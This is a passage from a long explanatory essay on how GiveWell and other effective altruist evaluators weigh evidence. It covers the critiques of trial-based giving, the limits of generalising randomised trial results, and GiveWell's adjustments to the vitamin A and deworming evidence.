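Evaluators can defend their preference for strong evidence without claiming that trials are the only source of knowledge, because weak evidence is itself a reason to expect less. Many attempts to help people achieve less than their supporters hope, and when nobody has tested a programme, the estimate of its benefits usually comes from people who believe in it. Donors backed the PlayPump on that basis. If campaigners claim that their work does 100 times as much good as cash, but similar claims have usually turned out to be ten times too high, a sensible donor would value the campaign about the same as a well-tested programme that does 10 times as much good as cash.

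Doubt about whether a programme works is a reason to discount its estimated benefits, but critics object that evaluators exclude such programmes altogether. If evaluators discounted a speculative programme in proportion to their doubt, it would still rank above better-tested ones when its potential benefits were large enough. The right discount for political work is also mostly guesswork. Evaluators have seen many tested programmes disappoint, but they have no comparable record for campaigns because so few people have measured their results.

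Effective altruists also reply that they do fund speculative work. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), written for what is now Coefficient Giving. He compares it to venture capital, where a few huge successes pay for many failures, and says a funder should be willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail if the possible gain is large enough. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. Gabriel acknowledges that Coefficient Giving used natural experiments to conclude that campaigning for American prison reform was cost-effective.

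The movement as a whole was never limited to what trials can test. But hits-based giving relies on the judgment of professional grantmakers with a very large budget, and someone who gave $1,000 to a charity on GiveWell's list in 2016 took no part in it. A funder can also defend almost any run of failures by saying that the hit is still to come, so outsiders may wait decades to learn whether the approach works.

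In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018), the philosopher Brian Berkey argues that nothing in effective altruism's core commitments excludes institutional change. If a campaign would do more good than a health programme, effective altruists should support the campaign. Some critics want donors to choose the campaign even when it would do less good, a view Berkey considers much harder to believe. He also accuses some critics of having grand plans for institutions but asking very little of individuals. Lechterman replies that the better critics ask for much more than voting and writing to a representative.

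Berkey is right about the principles, but most of the complaint concerns practice. A donor can sincerely accept that reform might be best and still never fund any, because there is never the kind of evidence for it that the donor trusts. Crary agrees that effective altruists can answer part of the criticism by widening what they evaluate. She thinks they would still be confused, because trying to change a society's norms is unpredictable political work, and its results are not like the effects of a medicine. That may be so, but a donor choosing between two campaigns still has to form some view of what each would achieve.

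### What happens when measurers fund politics

Lechterman agrees with much of the case for institutional reform but doubts that effective altruists would be good at funding it. He takes an example from Peter Singer, who praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers. Singer compared the campaign's cost with the increase in the farm budget and estimated a one-year return of 580%.

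Lechterman thinks this is the wrong measure. The government could reverse the decision in its next budget, and a smaller gain that lasted would be worth more. The campaign's budget also leaves out the decades Oxfam spent building expertise and local partnerships and learning from mistakes, which he thinks made the success possible. Oxfam could not have done that work if donors had demanded a return on every campaign. He adds that even a failed campaign might have strengthened the idea that a country's oil belongs to its people.

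He cites the political scientist Steven Teles, who distinguishes funding for specific policy wins from long-term funding for organisations and movements. According to Teles, liberal American foundations became preoccupied with measured results from the 1970s to the 2000s, while conservative ones built up organisations and left them alone, and the conservatives came to dominate the public agenda. Gabriel makes a related point about abolitionists and civil rights activists, who kept going when the odds seemed to turn against them. Effective altruists, who aim to switch causes as the evidence changes, might have given up too soon.

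These histories are some evidence for patient funding, but conservatives may have succeeded for many reasons besides how they were funded, and movements that persisted and failed are easier to forget. If a lost campaign can count as a good investment, donors will also struggle to tell a promising organisation from one that is wasting their money.

Lechterman also objects that a turn to politics could let rich donors drown out everyone else, even if every campaign worked. Reasonable people disagree about reforms, and effective altruists tend to have more money than their opponents. He compares them with the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations, which spent nearly two decades promoting competition and performance-based evaluation in American public schools. The foundations funded advocacy groups, helped elect sympathetic officials and offered conditional grants to schools that were short of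 cash.

Critics fault effective altruists for staying out of politics, but would also have good reason to object if they got involved. Effective altruists can avoid some of this difficulty by funding *technical assistance*, meaning advice and support for a government's own programme, instead of delivering goods directly. Lechterman cites the philosopher Mathias Risse, who doubts that outsiders can import the conditions for development but accepts technical assistance as one of the few useful things they can offer.

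### Where GiveWell's money went in 2025

GiveWell's grants provide a partial test of the charge. Its four current Top Charities received 71% of the money it directed in 2022 and 29% in 2025. This drop is a weaker answer to the critics than it appears, because the largest item outside the Top Charities in 2025 was $63 million to Malaria Consortium for mosquito nets, which the Against Malaria Foundation also supplies as a Top Charity. The table groups the grants and donations that GiveWell lists for 2025.

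| Use of the money | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Top Charities | $125 million | 29% |
| Nets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A through other programmes | $79 million | 18% |
| Malnutrition treatment | $37 million | 9% |
| Water quality | $35 million | 8% |
| Vaccination, apart from New Incentives | $30 million | 7% |
| Iron supplements and fortified food | $28 million | 7% |
| Livelihoods | $12 million | 3% |
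| Health systems strengthening | $4 million | 1% |
| Everything else, mostly other health programmes and research | $78 million | 18% |

Nearly half the money therefore went to the Top Charities or funded the same products in other ways. The rest shows that GiveWell doesn't rely only on trials. For instance, a trial that left severely malnourished children untreated would be unethical, so evaluators have to judge that treatment partly from other evidence. But the money still went overwhelmingly to health. No category covers trade rules, taxation or national economic policy, and the livelihoods money went largely to research and pilots.

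Technical assistance has become a visible part of GiveWell's work, though a small one judging by grant titles. Four of the 2025 grants have technical assistance or technical support in their titles, and they total $11.6 million. The largest, for $6.5 million, went to Fika, which builds rural footbridges, for work in Uganda and Rwanda. Two others paid for technical support units after the United States cut foreign aid. The real total is higher, since some grants with other titles also support government-run programmes. Technical assistance is harder to assess than deliveries of nets, because a government would usually have done something without the advice.

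GiveWell spent more on producing the kind of evidence it already favoured, such as randomised trials. Grants whose titles mention a randomised trial came to at least $26 million, though some of that money also pays for delivering the programmes under study. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026) describes a long-term shift from evaluating existing programmes to generating the evidence needed for better grants. This helps a promising health programme that nobody has yet studied, but not a campaign for fairer trade rules, because more money wouldn't make the campaign easier to test.

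The new money will probably strengthen this pattern. Of the $3.5 billion in additional commitments Reid announced in November 2026, $2 billion is for malaria. Part of the malaria money will go through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, and will support only work that meets GiveWell's cost-effectiveness threshold. GiveWell will be working with much larger institutions, mostly to expand the kinds of work it already trusts.

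### What donors give up

GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, a November 2026 post, recommends the All Grants Fund mainly for a practical reason. GiveWell is growing quickly and writes that "flexibility matters more than it used to". It doesn't say that critics of trials were right. The advice isn't entirely new either, because GiveWell also made this fund its top recommendation at the end of 2022, a few months after opening it.

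The recommendation answers one version of the criticism. GiveWell pays for pilots, research and advice to governments, and asks donors to fund all of them, so it is no longer limited to what trials have already proved. Gabriel wanted evaluators to accept more kinds of evidence and to help organisations produce it, and GiveWell now does some of both. This does much less to address Hillebrandt and Halstead's argument, which was about national economies, because GiveWell has widened its search mainly within global health.

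Donors to GiveWell's All Grants Fund lose some certainty. Someone who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation can read about the trials and follow the calculation from nets to lives saved, whereas a donor to the fund pays for a mixture of more than a hundred grants a year and has to trust GiveWell's judgment about most of them. GiveWell believes that these grants together are the best use of additional money, but that is a forecast about programmes with shorter track records. In some new areas, GiveWell has also decided to move faster than usual, which it describes as learning over time instead of building a high degree of confidence first.

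This is a reasonable exchange for a donor who trusts GiveWell and wants the highest expected benefit, since a list restricted to near-certainties will leave out some options with higher expected benefit. Donors who came to GiveWell because they didn't want to rely on anyone's judgment can still choose the Top Charities Fund. But GiveWell warned in 2022 that a gift to that fund may lead it to spend its flexible money on something else, so the gift could in effect fund a riskier grant.

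## Applying trial results to new places

Donors who insist on trials still have to predict what their money will do, because a trial measures a programme's average effect on its past participants, and a donation funds the next round, usually somewhere else and often years later. For example, most of the main trials of vitamin A supplements took place in the 1980s and 1990s. GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024) uses them to estimate how many children the same capsules will save now in countries such as Guinea, Niger and Mali.

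To get from the trials to the grant, an evaluator has to assume that:

- the trials measured the effect correctly for the people in them;
- the people the grant will reach would respond, on average, as the participants did;
- whoever runs the programme now will deliver it about as well;
- nothing already available to those people does the same job;
- the effect will stay the same when the programme expands from some villages to a whole region.

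GiveWell accounts for doubts about these assumptions with *validity adjustments*, which usually reduce the effect found in the trials. An internal validity adjustment allows for the chance that this effect is wrong even for the trial participants. An external validity adjustment allows for differences in recipients and delivery between the trials and the new programme.

### What randomisation secures

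In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that people trust trials too much. They have no objection to trials as such. Their first complaint is about the belief that random assignment makes the two groups equal. Researchers estimate an effect by subtracting the average outcome in the comparison group from the average in the treated group, and that difference has two parts:

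measured difference = average effect on the people treated + chance imbalance in everything else

Random assignment makes the imbalance between the groups zero on average over endless repetitions of a trial, but in any single trial it can be any size. If more of the sickliest children end up in the comparison group, a supplement will look better than it is. In an evaluation manual, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank say that an estimate from a randomised trial "constitutes the true impact of the program". Deaton and Cartwright call this claim false. Randomisation does let researchers calculate how large the chance error is likely to be, and the error tends to shrink as the trial grows, so the problem is manageable in a well-run trial with many thousands of participants.

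Their second complaint matters more to donors. Participants are rarely a random sample of any wider population, and a programme needs help from its surroundings. A television left on can burn a house down, but only with something like a wiring fault or tinder nearby. Deaton and Cartwright call such conditions *support factors*, and write each person's outcome roughly as

Y = θ(w) × T + other causes

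Here T is 1 for people who receive the programme and 0 for everyone else, w is the support factors in a person's life, and θ(w) is the programme's effect on someone with those factors. A trial estimates the average of θ(w) among its participants. That estimate applies to another place only if the average of θ(w) is the same there.

Suppose a supplement prevents 30% of deaths among children who lack vitamin A and none among other children, and that without it both groups die at the same rate. A perfect trial would find a 24% fall in deaths in a place where 80% of children lack the vitamin, but only a 6% fall where 20% do. Both results are correct, but researchers couldn't predict one from the other unless they had measured how common the deficiency is in each place and knew that the supplement's effect depends on it.

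Repeating a trial doesn't establish that its result will hold in a new place. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns from experience to expect food from the farmer every morning, until he wrings her neck on Christmas morning. A randomised trial would have led her to the same mistaken conclusion, because she didn't understand why the farmer was feeding her.

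Sometimes there are good reasons to expect a result to hold elsewhere. Conditional cash transfers, which pay parents who send their children to school or take them to a clinic, have worked in many countries. For them to work, parents must want the money and not much mind the schooling or vaccines, and schools and clinics must be close enough and well enough staffed to serve them. Those conditions are common. Even so, 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. A donor could reasonably expect the transfers to help in a new country but still have little idea how much they would achieve per dollar.

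This undermines comparisons between programmes tested in different places. J-PAL once compared ways to get children into school by the extra years of education each produced per $100. Deworming in Kenya produced 11.91 years and conditional cash transfers in Mexico produced 0.01. The comparison would help a donor choose between those two projects, but it would be little help in choosing a programme to fund in Ghana unless both results hold there.

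Deaton and Cartwright also describe programmes that fail in a new place because people there can already get something similar. A package of livestock, training and other support for very poor families brought lasting benefits in five of the six countries where one large study tested it. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the result in South India, where the comparison group had access to much the same help. Expanding a programme can even reverse its effect. If a few cocoa farmers in a trial use fertiliser better, they harvest and earn more, but if all cocoa farmers do it, the price may fall so far that they end up poorer.

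### Asking what will work here

The philosopher Kathryn Joyce applies this argument to effective altruism in *Assessing Evidence for Purposes of Effective Altruism* (2023). By her account, effective altruists use trials to find programmes that work in general, then expect them to work in any ordinary place where staff copy the original faithfully. She wants evaluators to ask "what will work here?" instead of "what works?" They would start from a particular place and check whether the causes the programme relies on are present there.

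Joyce accepts that the general question suits some treatments. Paracetamol lowers fevers in people of different ages, heights and countries because it relies on a biological process that nearly all people share. She contrasts this with Head Start, a free American preschool programme for children from low-income families. Its average effect across the country is positive but modest, which makes it look like poor value. Researchers who compared individual sites found that Head Start was highly effective at some and made almost no difference at others. An evaluator who looked only at the national average might reject the programme even at the sites where it works well.

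A donor could do much more good by finding out where a programme works before funding it. Suppose a programme does 20 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark in one district out of four, and nothing in the other three. Its average is 5 times the benchmark, which is below the funding bar of 6. Spreading $10 million evenly across the districts would do as much good as $50 million spent at the benchmark. If the donor could identify the right districts for $1 million and spend the other $9 million there, it would do as much good as $180 million spent at the benchmark.

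Joyce thinks evaluators could predict whether a programme will work in a new place by combining trials with theory, other kinds of research and the knowledge of people who live there. They would look at resources, infrastructure, local customs and anything that might block the programme or make it redundant. She concedes that this information is hard to get in advance, and that evaluators will usually be able to conclude only that a programme will probably work. She points out that GiveWell is already wary of generalising from education studies because schools and settings differ so much, and she thinks the same caution should apply to many other anti-poverty programmes.

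### How much results vary

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2019), the economist Eva Vivalt measured how well existing studies of a type of programme predict the result of a similar study. Her data covered 20 types of programme and came from 635 evaluations, 474 of them randomised trials. She paired each programme with an outcome, such as bed nets with malaria. For the median pair, the prediction had the right direction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. If a programme raised school attendance by 10 percentage points on average, a prediction for a new place would typically be wrong by about 21 points.

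The published version, Vivalt (2020), also found large variation. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, quotes slightly worse figures from it: the right direction 61% of the time and an error of about 249%.

These numbers overstate the problem somewhat. The error measure gives extra weight to very large misses. In an earlier summary on a World Bank blog, Vivalt put the median gap between a study and the average for its programme at a little under 50%. A programme that achieves almost nothing will also score close to 50% on direction, however consistent its results are, because small positive and negative findings will be about equally common. But sampling error, which affects any finite study, accounted for only 9% of the variation.

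Predictions of the direction of an effect were right at least 90% of the time for bed nets and malaria, cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of small loans and financial literacy training, predictions were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Vivalt found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after adjusting for study size. This matters for GiveWell's technical assistance grants, because an evaluator who applied results from a charity's trial to a health ministry's programme would probably overestimate the programme's effect.

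In a comment under *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show...*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, Vivalt wrote that a result from Kenya doesn't generalise very well even to Kenya. Location can be a better guide for health programmes, because their effects depend on how common a disease is and diseases cluster geographically. She also suspected, without firm evidence yet, that small details of delivery often outweigh what researchers know about how a programme works. If she is right, Joyce's approach will be harder than it sounds, because an evaluator would need to know about the team delivering the programme as well as the district. According to the same discussion, the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks generalising is much less of a problem and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it.

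Some trial results that seem not to hold in new places were too high to begin with, so an evaluator who blames only local conditions would look for the wrong remedy. *Generalisability* describes a comparison of trials of "nudges", small changes meant to influence behaviour. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American organisations that use nudges in practice. Journals had mostly published the successes, and this selective publication explained about 70% of the difference.

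### How GiveWell adjusts a trial result

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) lists its internal adjustments for several programmes. GiveWell takes the result for seasonal malaria medicine "more-or-less at face value" because the trials seemed well conducted and had mostly consistent results. It multiplies the result for vitamin A by 0.74 and the long-run income effect of deworming by 0.13. It also discounts the evidence on treating malnutrition fairly steeply because that evidence isn't randomised.

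GiveWell gives two main reasons for discounting vitamin A. Many of the trials took place before researchers began registering their plans in advance, a practice that makes it harder to report only the flattering results. Researchers also don't fully understand how the supplement prevents deaths. It should work mainly by reducing measles and diarrhoea, but its measured effects on those illnesses are smaller than the fall in deaths would suggest.

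The size of the discount is a judgment. The *Vitamin A Supplementation Intervention Report* by SoGive, another charity evaluator, starts with the same 24% fall in child deaths but multiplies it by 0.85 to allow for doubt about how to combine the trials. The 24% comes from a method that assumes the true effect varies from place to place, which gives smaller trials a good deal of weight. If the true effect is assumed to be the same everywhere, the largest trial dominates and the estimated fall in deaths is 12%. That trial ran in India from 1999 to 2004 and included about a million children, more than all the earlier trials put together. It found no statistically significant effect on deaths.

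The method that lets the effect vary between trials fits the evidence better, since the trials disagree so much. But it gives only an average across past trials, and a donor needs to know whether the next district resembles the sites of the older trials or those of the Indian one. *Is routine vitamin A supplementation still justified for children in Nepal* recalculated the effect using only the six trials that best concealed who would be assigned to which group, and found a 9% fall in deaths. In the two trials published since 2000, the fall was 4%, and the data were compatible with anything from an 11% fall to a 3% rise. The Indian trial must supply nearly all the children in both calculations, so the two results are hardly independent of that trial or of each other.

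GiveWell then makes an external adjustment for improvements in child health since the trials. This accounts for changes in how many children lack vitamin A and in the share of child deaths caused by illnesses the supplement can affect, mainly diarrhoea and measles. In 2024 the adjustment removed between 41% and 79% of the remaining effect, depending on the place. A simplified calculation shows how the discounts combine. The 24% and the internal adjustment of 25% are GiveWell's. The other inputs are invented, and chosen so that the result matches GiveWell's estimate for Guinea.

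| Step | Multiply by | Fall in child deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of the trials | | 24% |
| Doubts about the trials themselves | 0.75 | 18% |
| Share of children lacking vitamin A falls from 60% to 36% | 0.60 | 10.8% |
| Share of deaths from diarrhoea and measles falls from 40% to 22% | 0.55 | 5.9% |

GiveWell expected the supplements to cut child deaths in Guinea by 6%. It estimated that every $1 million would reach about 413,000 children who would otherwise have gone without them. About 1.3% of such children die each year, so the programme would avert 313 deaths at about $3,000 each, before adjustments for factors such as other funders' behaviour. Using the trials' 24% reduction instead would have lowered that estimate to about $800. GiveWell's own range for the effect in Guinea was 1% to 9%. Across that range, the programme's estimated value varied from 2 to 17 times that of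 cash transfers, more than it did for any other input GiveWell tested.

Adjusting a trial result for local conditions works only if the evaluator has identified the support factors that matter. Deaton and Cartwright's criticism on this point applies to one of GiveWell's Top Charities. GiveWell adjusts for vitamin A deficiency, diarrhoea and measles, but acknowledges that these factors don't appear to explain why the original trials gave such different results, so it may be adjusting for the wrong things.

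GiveWell has since revised the figures. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 27* (2026), deaths fell by an average of 19% in the trials, and GiveWell expects a fall of 1% to 11% in the places it models. It still rates its latest vitamin A grant to Helen Keller Intl at 25 times the benchmark. A small effect can still be good value when a year of supplements costs about $2 per child, and GiveWell says the new analysis helps it choose the locations where supplements do the most good. This is close to asking what will work in a particular place, although each estimate still starts from trials done elsewhere.

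### Where the criticism is strongest

Joyce's argument is most damaging for education, training and other programmes that rely on people changing their behaviour. The success of a teaching method depends on teachers, pupils, families and the rest of the school, and researchers seldom know which of these mattered. A vaccine or malaria drug relies mostly on biology, so an evaluator can often measure how common the disease is in a new place and adjust the estimate with some confidence. This is one reason health programmes dominate GiveWell's recommendations. An excellent teaching programme may do just as much good, but GiveWell would find it harder to predict where.

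The division isn't strict, because cash transfers and text reminders were among Vivalt's most predictable programmes, and both work by changing behaviour. Drugs need support factors too, because even when a drug works perfectly, someone has to deliver it and caregivers have to give it to their children. GiveWell is confident about seasonal malaria medicine in West Africa but has substantial doubts about how well the drugs work in eastern and southern Africa. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) also mentions an observational study of large-scale programmes that found smaller effects than the trials.

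Local evidence can also make an estimate worse. Some mosquitoes resist the insecticide on bed nets, so GiveWell had good reason to adjust for local resistance. It used laboratory tests from each country, but the results were too inconsistent to show how resistance differed between countries. In many countries the share of mosquitoes killed ranged from 0% to 100% between tests. Using national averages, GiveWell cut the expected effect of nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, which made a net in Nigeria look about twice as effective as the same net in Chad. In 2023 GiveWell concluded that this difference was probably mostly noise and might have been directing money away from Chad, and that it should correct the estimates.

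GiveWell admits that it doesn't know whether its discounts bring its estimates closer to the truth, because it hardly ever observes the true effect. A new trial in the right place would help it check, but detecting a small effect requires a very large trial. If 1.3% of children die each year, a standard calculation suggests that a one-year trial would need about 36,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a 24% fall in deaths. To detect a 6% fall, it would need about 640,000, and more still if researchers randomized whole villages instead of individual children.

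GiveWell is exploring whether a new randomised trial of vitamin A supplements might be feasible. In August 2025 it also recommended a $9,860 grant for researchers at the University of Basel to work out whether it is possible to measure the effect of vitamin A in fortified food on child deaths. The grant pays only for about six months of planning. In 2024 GiveWell was relying partly on surveys of vitamin A deficiency that were 10 to 20 years old. New surveys should cost much less than a mortality trial, but they will improve the estimates only if deficiency determines how many lives the supplements save, which existing trials don't clearly show.

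## Deworming: a recommendation built on one long-running study

GiveWell discounts the evidence for deworming much more heavily than the evidence for vitamin A, keeping only 13% of the measured effect on income. It still recommended deworming charities from 2011 to 2022, and by 2022 it had directed more than $163 million to them. The recommendation rested mainly on one trial in Kenya, and researchers have followed its participants for more than two decades.

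Children pick up parasitic worms from contaminated soil and water. Light infections often cause no symptoms, while heavy ones can cause anaemia and stunt growth. Testing a child costs more than treating one, so programmes usually give pills to every pupil in a school, at about $1 per child per year.

### The trial and its follow-ups

In 1998 an aid organisation began a programme to hand out deworming pills at 75 primary schools in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Long-run and Intergenerational Impacts of Child Health Gains from Deworming in Kenya*, more than 90% of people there had worms, and over a third of those had moderate to heavy infections. The organisers listed the schools by area and enrolment and put every third school in the same group, which works much like a random draw. The first 25 schools started treatment in 1998,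 the next 25 in 1999 and the last 25 in 2001.

Every school therefore eventually got the pills. All the long-run results compare pupils who had more deworming with pupils who had less, and the average difference is 2.4 years of treatment.

The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer published the first results in 2004. Test scores did not improve, but school attendance rose among treated pupils. It also rose among untreated pupils in the same schools and in schools nearby, presumably because fewer worms were spreading.

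Researchers then tracked about 7,500 of the pupils into adulthood. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* reports that after ten years, women who had received more deworming were 25% more likely to have attended secondary school, and men who had received more worked 17% more hours. In surveys at about 10, 15 and 20 years, those who had received more deworming consumed 14% more and earned 13% more per hour. Most of the gains went to men and to those who were older when the programme began.

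These effects are large for a few dollars' worth of pills, but the estimates are imprecise. Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues, who checked GiveWell's deworming work for the charity evaluator SoGive, report p-values of 0.297 for earnings and 0.058 for consumption. If deworming did nothing, chance would produce an earnings gap at least this large about 30% of the time and a consumption gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

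### The worm wars

Miguel and Kremer shared their data, and in 2015 two teams published reanalyses. GiveWell's *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* describes both. The first team, led by Aiken, found that because of a coding error, Miguel and Kremer had counted only the 12 nearest schools in their estimates for neighbouring schools. Correcting the error cut the total effect on attendance from 7.5 percentage points to 3.9, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the added uncertainty came from schools three to six kilometres away, and the effect stayed significant if those were left out. GiveWell had reanalysed the same data in 2012 and missed the error.

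The second team, led by Davey, used methods more familiar to epidemiologists. When they analysed the two years of the trial separately, the evidence for better attendance was weak in one year and moderate in the other. When they combined the years, the evidence was strong, though they thought the risk of bias was high. Neither team found an improvement in exam results.

GiveWell replied that the reanalyses changed little because its case depended on adult income, not school attendance. Its calculation did depend on income, but better attendance was one of the few plausible explanations of how a deworming pill could raise someone's pay ten years later. GiveWell acknowledged that the lack of a clear explanation was a serious problem.

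Reviews of the short-run trials made the problem worse. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded in 2015 that treating all children in an area "does not improve average nutritional status, haemoglobin, cognition, school performance, or survival" (quoted in de Silva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015, *Cochrane Reviews on Deworming and the Right to a Healthy, Worm-Free Life*). A 2019 review for the Campbell Collaboration, *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, pooled individual data on 31,945 participants in 19 trials and also found little effect on nutrition or cognition, although heavily infected children may benefit more.

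A group of economists that includes Miguel and Kremer disagrees. In *Meta-analysis and public policy*, Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024) found significant health benefits from mass treatment and called it cost-effective. The two sides' estimates of weight gain are similar. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of how countries treat neglected tropical diseases, lists Cochrane's 2019 estimate as 0.11 kg (range −0.01 to 0.24 kg) and the economists' as 0.13 kg (range 0.03 to 0.24 kg). They mostly disagree about whether a small average gain can be distinguished from zero.

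Neither figure accounts for the Kenyan incomes. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues calculate that the average improvement in nutrition is too small to explain them, and they call the path from deworming to higher income a "black box". They would normally expect a benefit to shrink at each step, since not every better-nourished child goes on to earn more, but here the early effects are barely detectable while the later ones are large.

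Cochrane left out the long-run Kenyan studies because the comparison schools eventually received treatment. GiveWell objected that this rule would exclude nearly every long-term study, since researchers are often ethically obliged to treat the comparison group later. Some evidence from outside the main sample makes it less likely that the Kenyan result is pure chance, though it helps little in estimating the size of the income gain. Children who were infants near the treated schools, and never took the pills in the trial, scored better on cognitive tests ten years later. In a separate trial in Uganda, children with more years of deworming did better in literacy and numeracy.

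### Deaths among the next generation

*Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported on the children of the 1998 pupils. Under-five deaths were 22% lower among those whose parents had received more deworming. The newest figures, from *Supplemental Appendix* (Walker, Asman and colleagues, 2026), cover 10,077 births. They show 17 fewer deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births, compared with 74 per 1,000 in the comparison group. The standard error is 7, so the plausible range for the reduction is roughly 3 to 31 deaths per 1,000 births. Other choices of weights and controls gave reductions of about 19% to 29%.

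GiveWell's case for deworming rests on income, so an effect of that size on child deaths would add a good deal to its value. But the mechanism is unclear here too. In the 2023 paper, measured changes in the parents' health, education, living standards, fertility and use of health care together explained only about a seventh of the fall in deaths. The fall in deaths before the age of one was not statistically significant.

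The researchers chose their main analysis in advance, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. GiveWell helped fund the work, and Kremer was once on the board of the charity Deworm the World. The larger limitation is that the new result comes from the same 75 schools. If the schools that started early happened to serve families with better prospects, that difference could affect attendance, income and child survival alike. Several good outcomes from one random assignment are therefore weaker evidence than the same outcomes from several trials.

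### From 11% to 1.4%

GiveWell averages the results on earnings and consumption from the three adult surveys to get an effect of 0.109 on the natural logarithm of income, or a rise in income of about 11%. Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, explains the next step.

GiveWell first estimates how much it would have expected deworming to raise income without the Kenyan income data. It considers the ways deworming might do this, such as by improving health, and judges how much each could contribute. This gives an initial estimate, called a prior, of about 1%. GiveWell then raises the estimate only slightly towards the trial result, to a best guess of about 1.4%, because the result is imprecise and hard to explain. Dividing 1.4% by the measured effect gives the multiplier of 0.13, which GiveWell calls a replicability adjustment.

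GiveWell combined several rough methods to get there, but a simple formula shows what the answer implies:

best guess = (1 − w) × prior + w × trial result

Here w is the weight on the trial. With a prior of 1% and a trial result of 10.9%, a best guess of 1.4% means that w is about 0.04, so the prior gets 96% of the weight. With the same weights, halving the trial result would lower the best guess to about 1.2%, while halving the prior would lower it to about 0.9%. GiveWell would probably never have recommended deworming without the Kenyan trial, but its best guess depends more on the judgment that 1% was a sensible prior than on the trial's result.

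The programme can still be worth funding after such a discount because it costs so little. In 2015 GiveWell cited an estimate by the Kenyan researchers that deworming produced $55.26 of benefit for $1.07. Multiplying that benefit by 0.13 leaves about $7, still almost seven times the cost. If treatment cost $20 per child, the same discount would make it a bad investment. In a later model that used the newer surveys, GiveWell estimated that its recommended deworming charities had 12 to 19 times the value of cash transfers.

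A best guess that deworming raises income by 1.4% could mean that it raises everyone's income slightly, or that it has a 13% chance of working as well as it seemed to in Kenya and an 87% chance of doing nothing for income. The expected benefit is the same in both cases. GiveWell has described deworming in the second way, as a small chance of large gains.

This reasoning is sound, but it could also justify almost any cheap programme with one spectacular result, so a lot depends on the size of the discount. GiveWell has no experiment that shows which multiplier is right, and using 0.05 instead of 0.13 would reduce the $55.26 to less than $3.

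### The argument over fading benefits

GiveWell assumed that the income gain from deworming began eight years after treatment and stayed constant for 40 years. In 2022 McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, tried to replicate the calculation and found that the measured gains shrank from one survey to the next. They estimated a decline of about 12% a year, which would cut the total benefit over 40 years by 60%. Nearly all the recommended deworming charities would then fall below GiveWell's bar, which at the time was 10 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers.

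GiveWell already knew about the decline. It told the institute that it had strong reasons to expect a constant effect and had discounted the result heavily, but it hadn't published this reasoning. McGuire and colleagues suspected that GiveWell was adjusting one part of the model to protect a conclusion it found plausible. They asked what purpose the analysis served if prior beliefs almost entirely determined its result.

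In his reply, Cohen agreed that GiveWell had given the decline too little weight, but he objected that the institute had started the decline from GiveWell's average for all three surveys. If a benefit fades, its value in the early years must be above the average, so the starting value should have been about twice as high. The institute accepted that a higher starting value was reasonable, and in February 2023 it revised its estimate of the loss from 60% or more to between 10% and 30%.

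GiveWell then reworked the model, treating each survey as a separate measurement.

| Survey | Measured effect on log income | Multiplier | GiveWell's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 years after treatment | 0.234 | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| About 15 years | 0.185 | 0.08 | 1.5% |
| About 20 years | 0.066 | 0.19 | 1.3% |
| All three averaged | 0.109 | 0.13 | 1.4% |

The measured effect fell by more than 70% between the first survey and the last, while GiveWell's best guess fell by less than a fifth. The multiplier changes because GiveWell discounts results more heavily the further they are from its prior. GiveWell was therefore following its method, not simply protecting its conclusion, but the method also means that the Kenyan surveys can hardly change the estimate, whatever their results.

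In this version of the model, the lifetime benefit was 19% lower than before. GiveWell weighted this version and the old one equally, so the final cut was 10%. It had some reason to doubt that the decline was real, because many participants were still in school at the first survey and researchers began counting farm profits only at the second. GiveWell also looked at ten other studies of childhood programmes and conditions with repeated adult follow-ups. Three suggested that effects fade, two suggested that they grow, and five were mixed. Cohen calls this review shallow and the 50% weight highly subjective.

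The institute could find the 40-year assumption because GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets. It couldn't find the reason for the assumption, and GiveWell admitted that its deworming analysis fell short of its own standards of transparency. The exchange led to corrections on both sides, and GiveWell said it would award the institute a prize. The amount at stake was modest. GiveWell estimated that if it had made the correction in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. Outsiders can use published spreadsheets to find inconsistencies between a model and its data, but not to determine the correct prior.

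### Jobs and happiness

SoGive spent about 200 hours on its own check. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues thought GiveWell's discount adequately accounted for the weak statistical significance. Their main objection was that some of the measured gain may have come at other workers' expense.

People who had received more deworming worked less in farming, which usually pays badly. Suppose one of them gets a town job that pays $200 a year more than farm work, and that someone from a comparison school would otherwise have had it. Society has gained nothing, because the job has only gone to a different person, but researchers would count the $200 difference between the two as a benefit of deworming. If the treated person is also better at the job, part of the gain is real.

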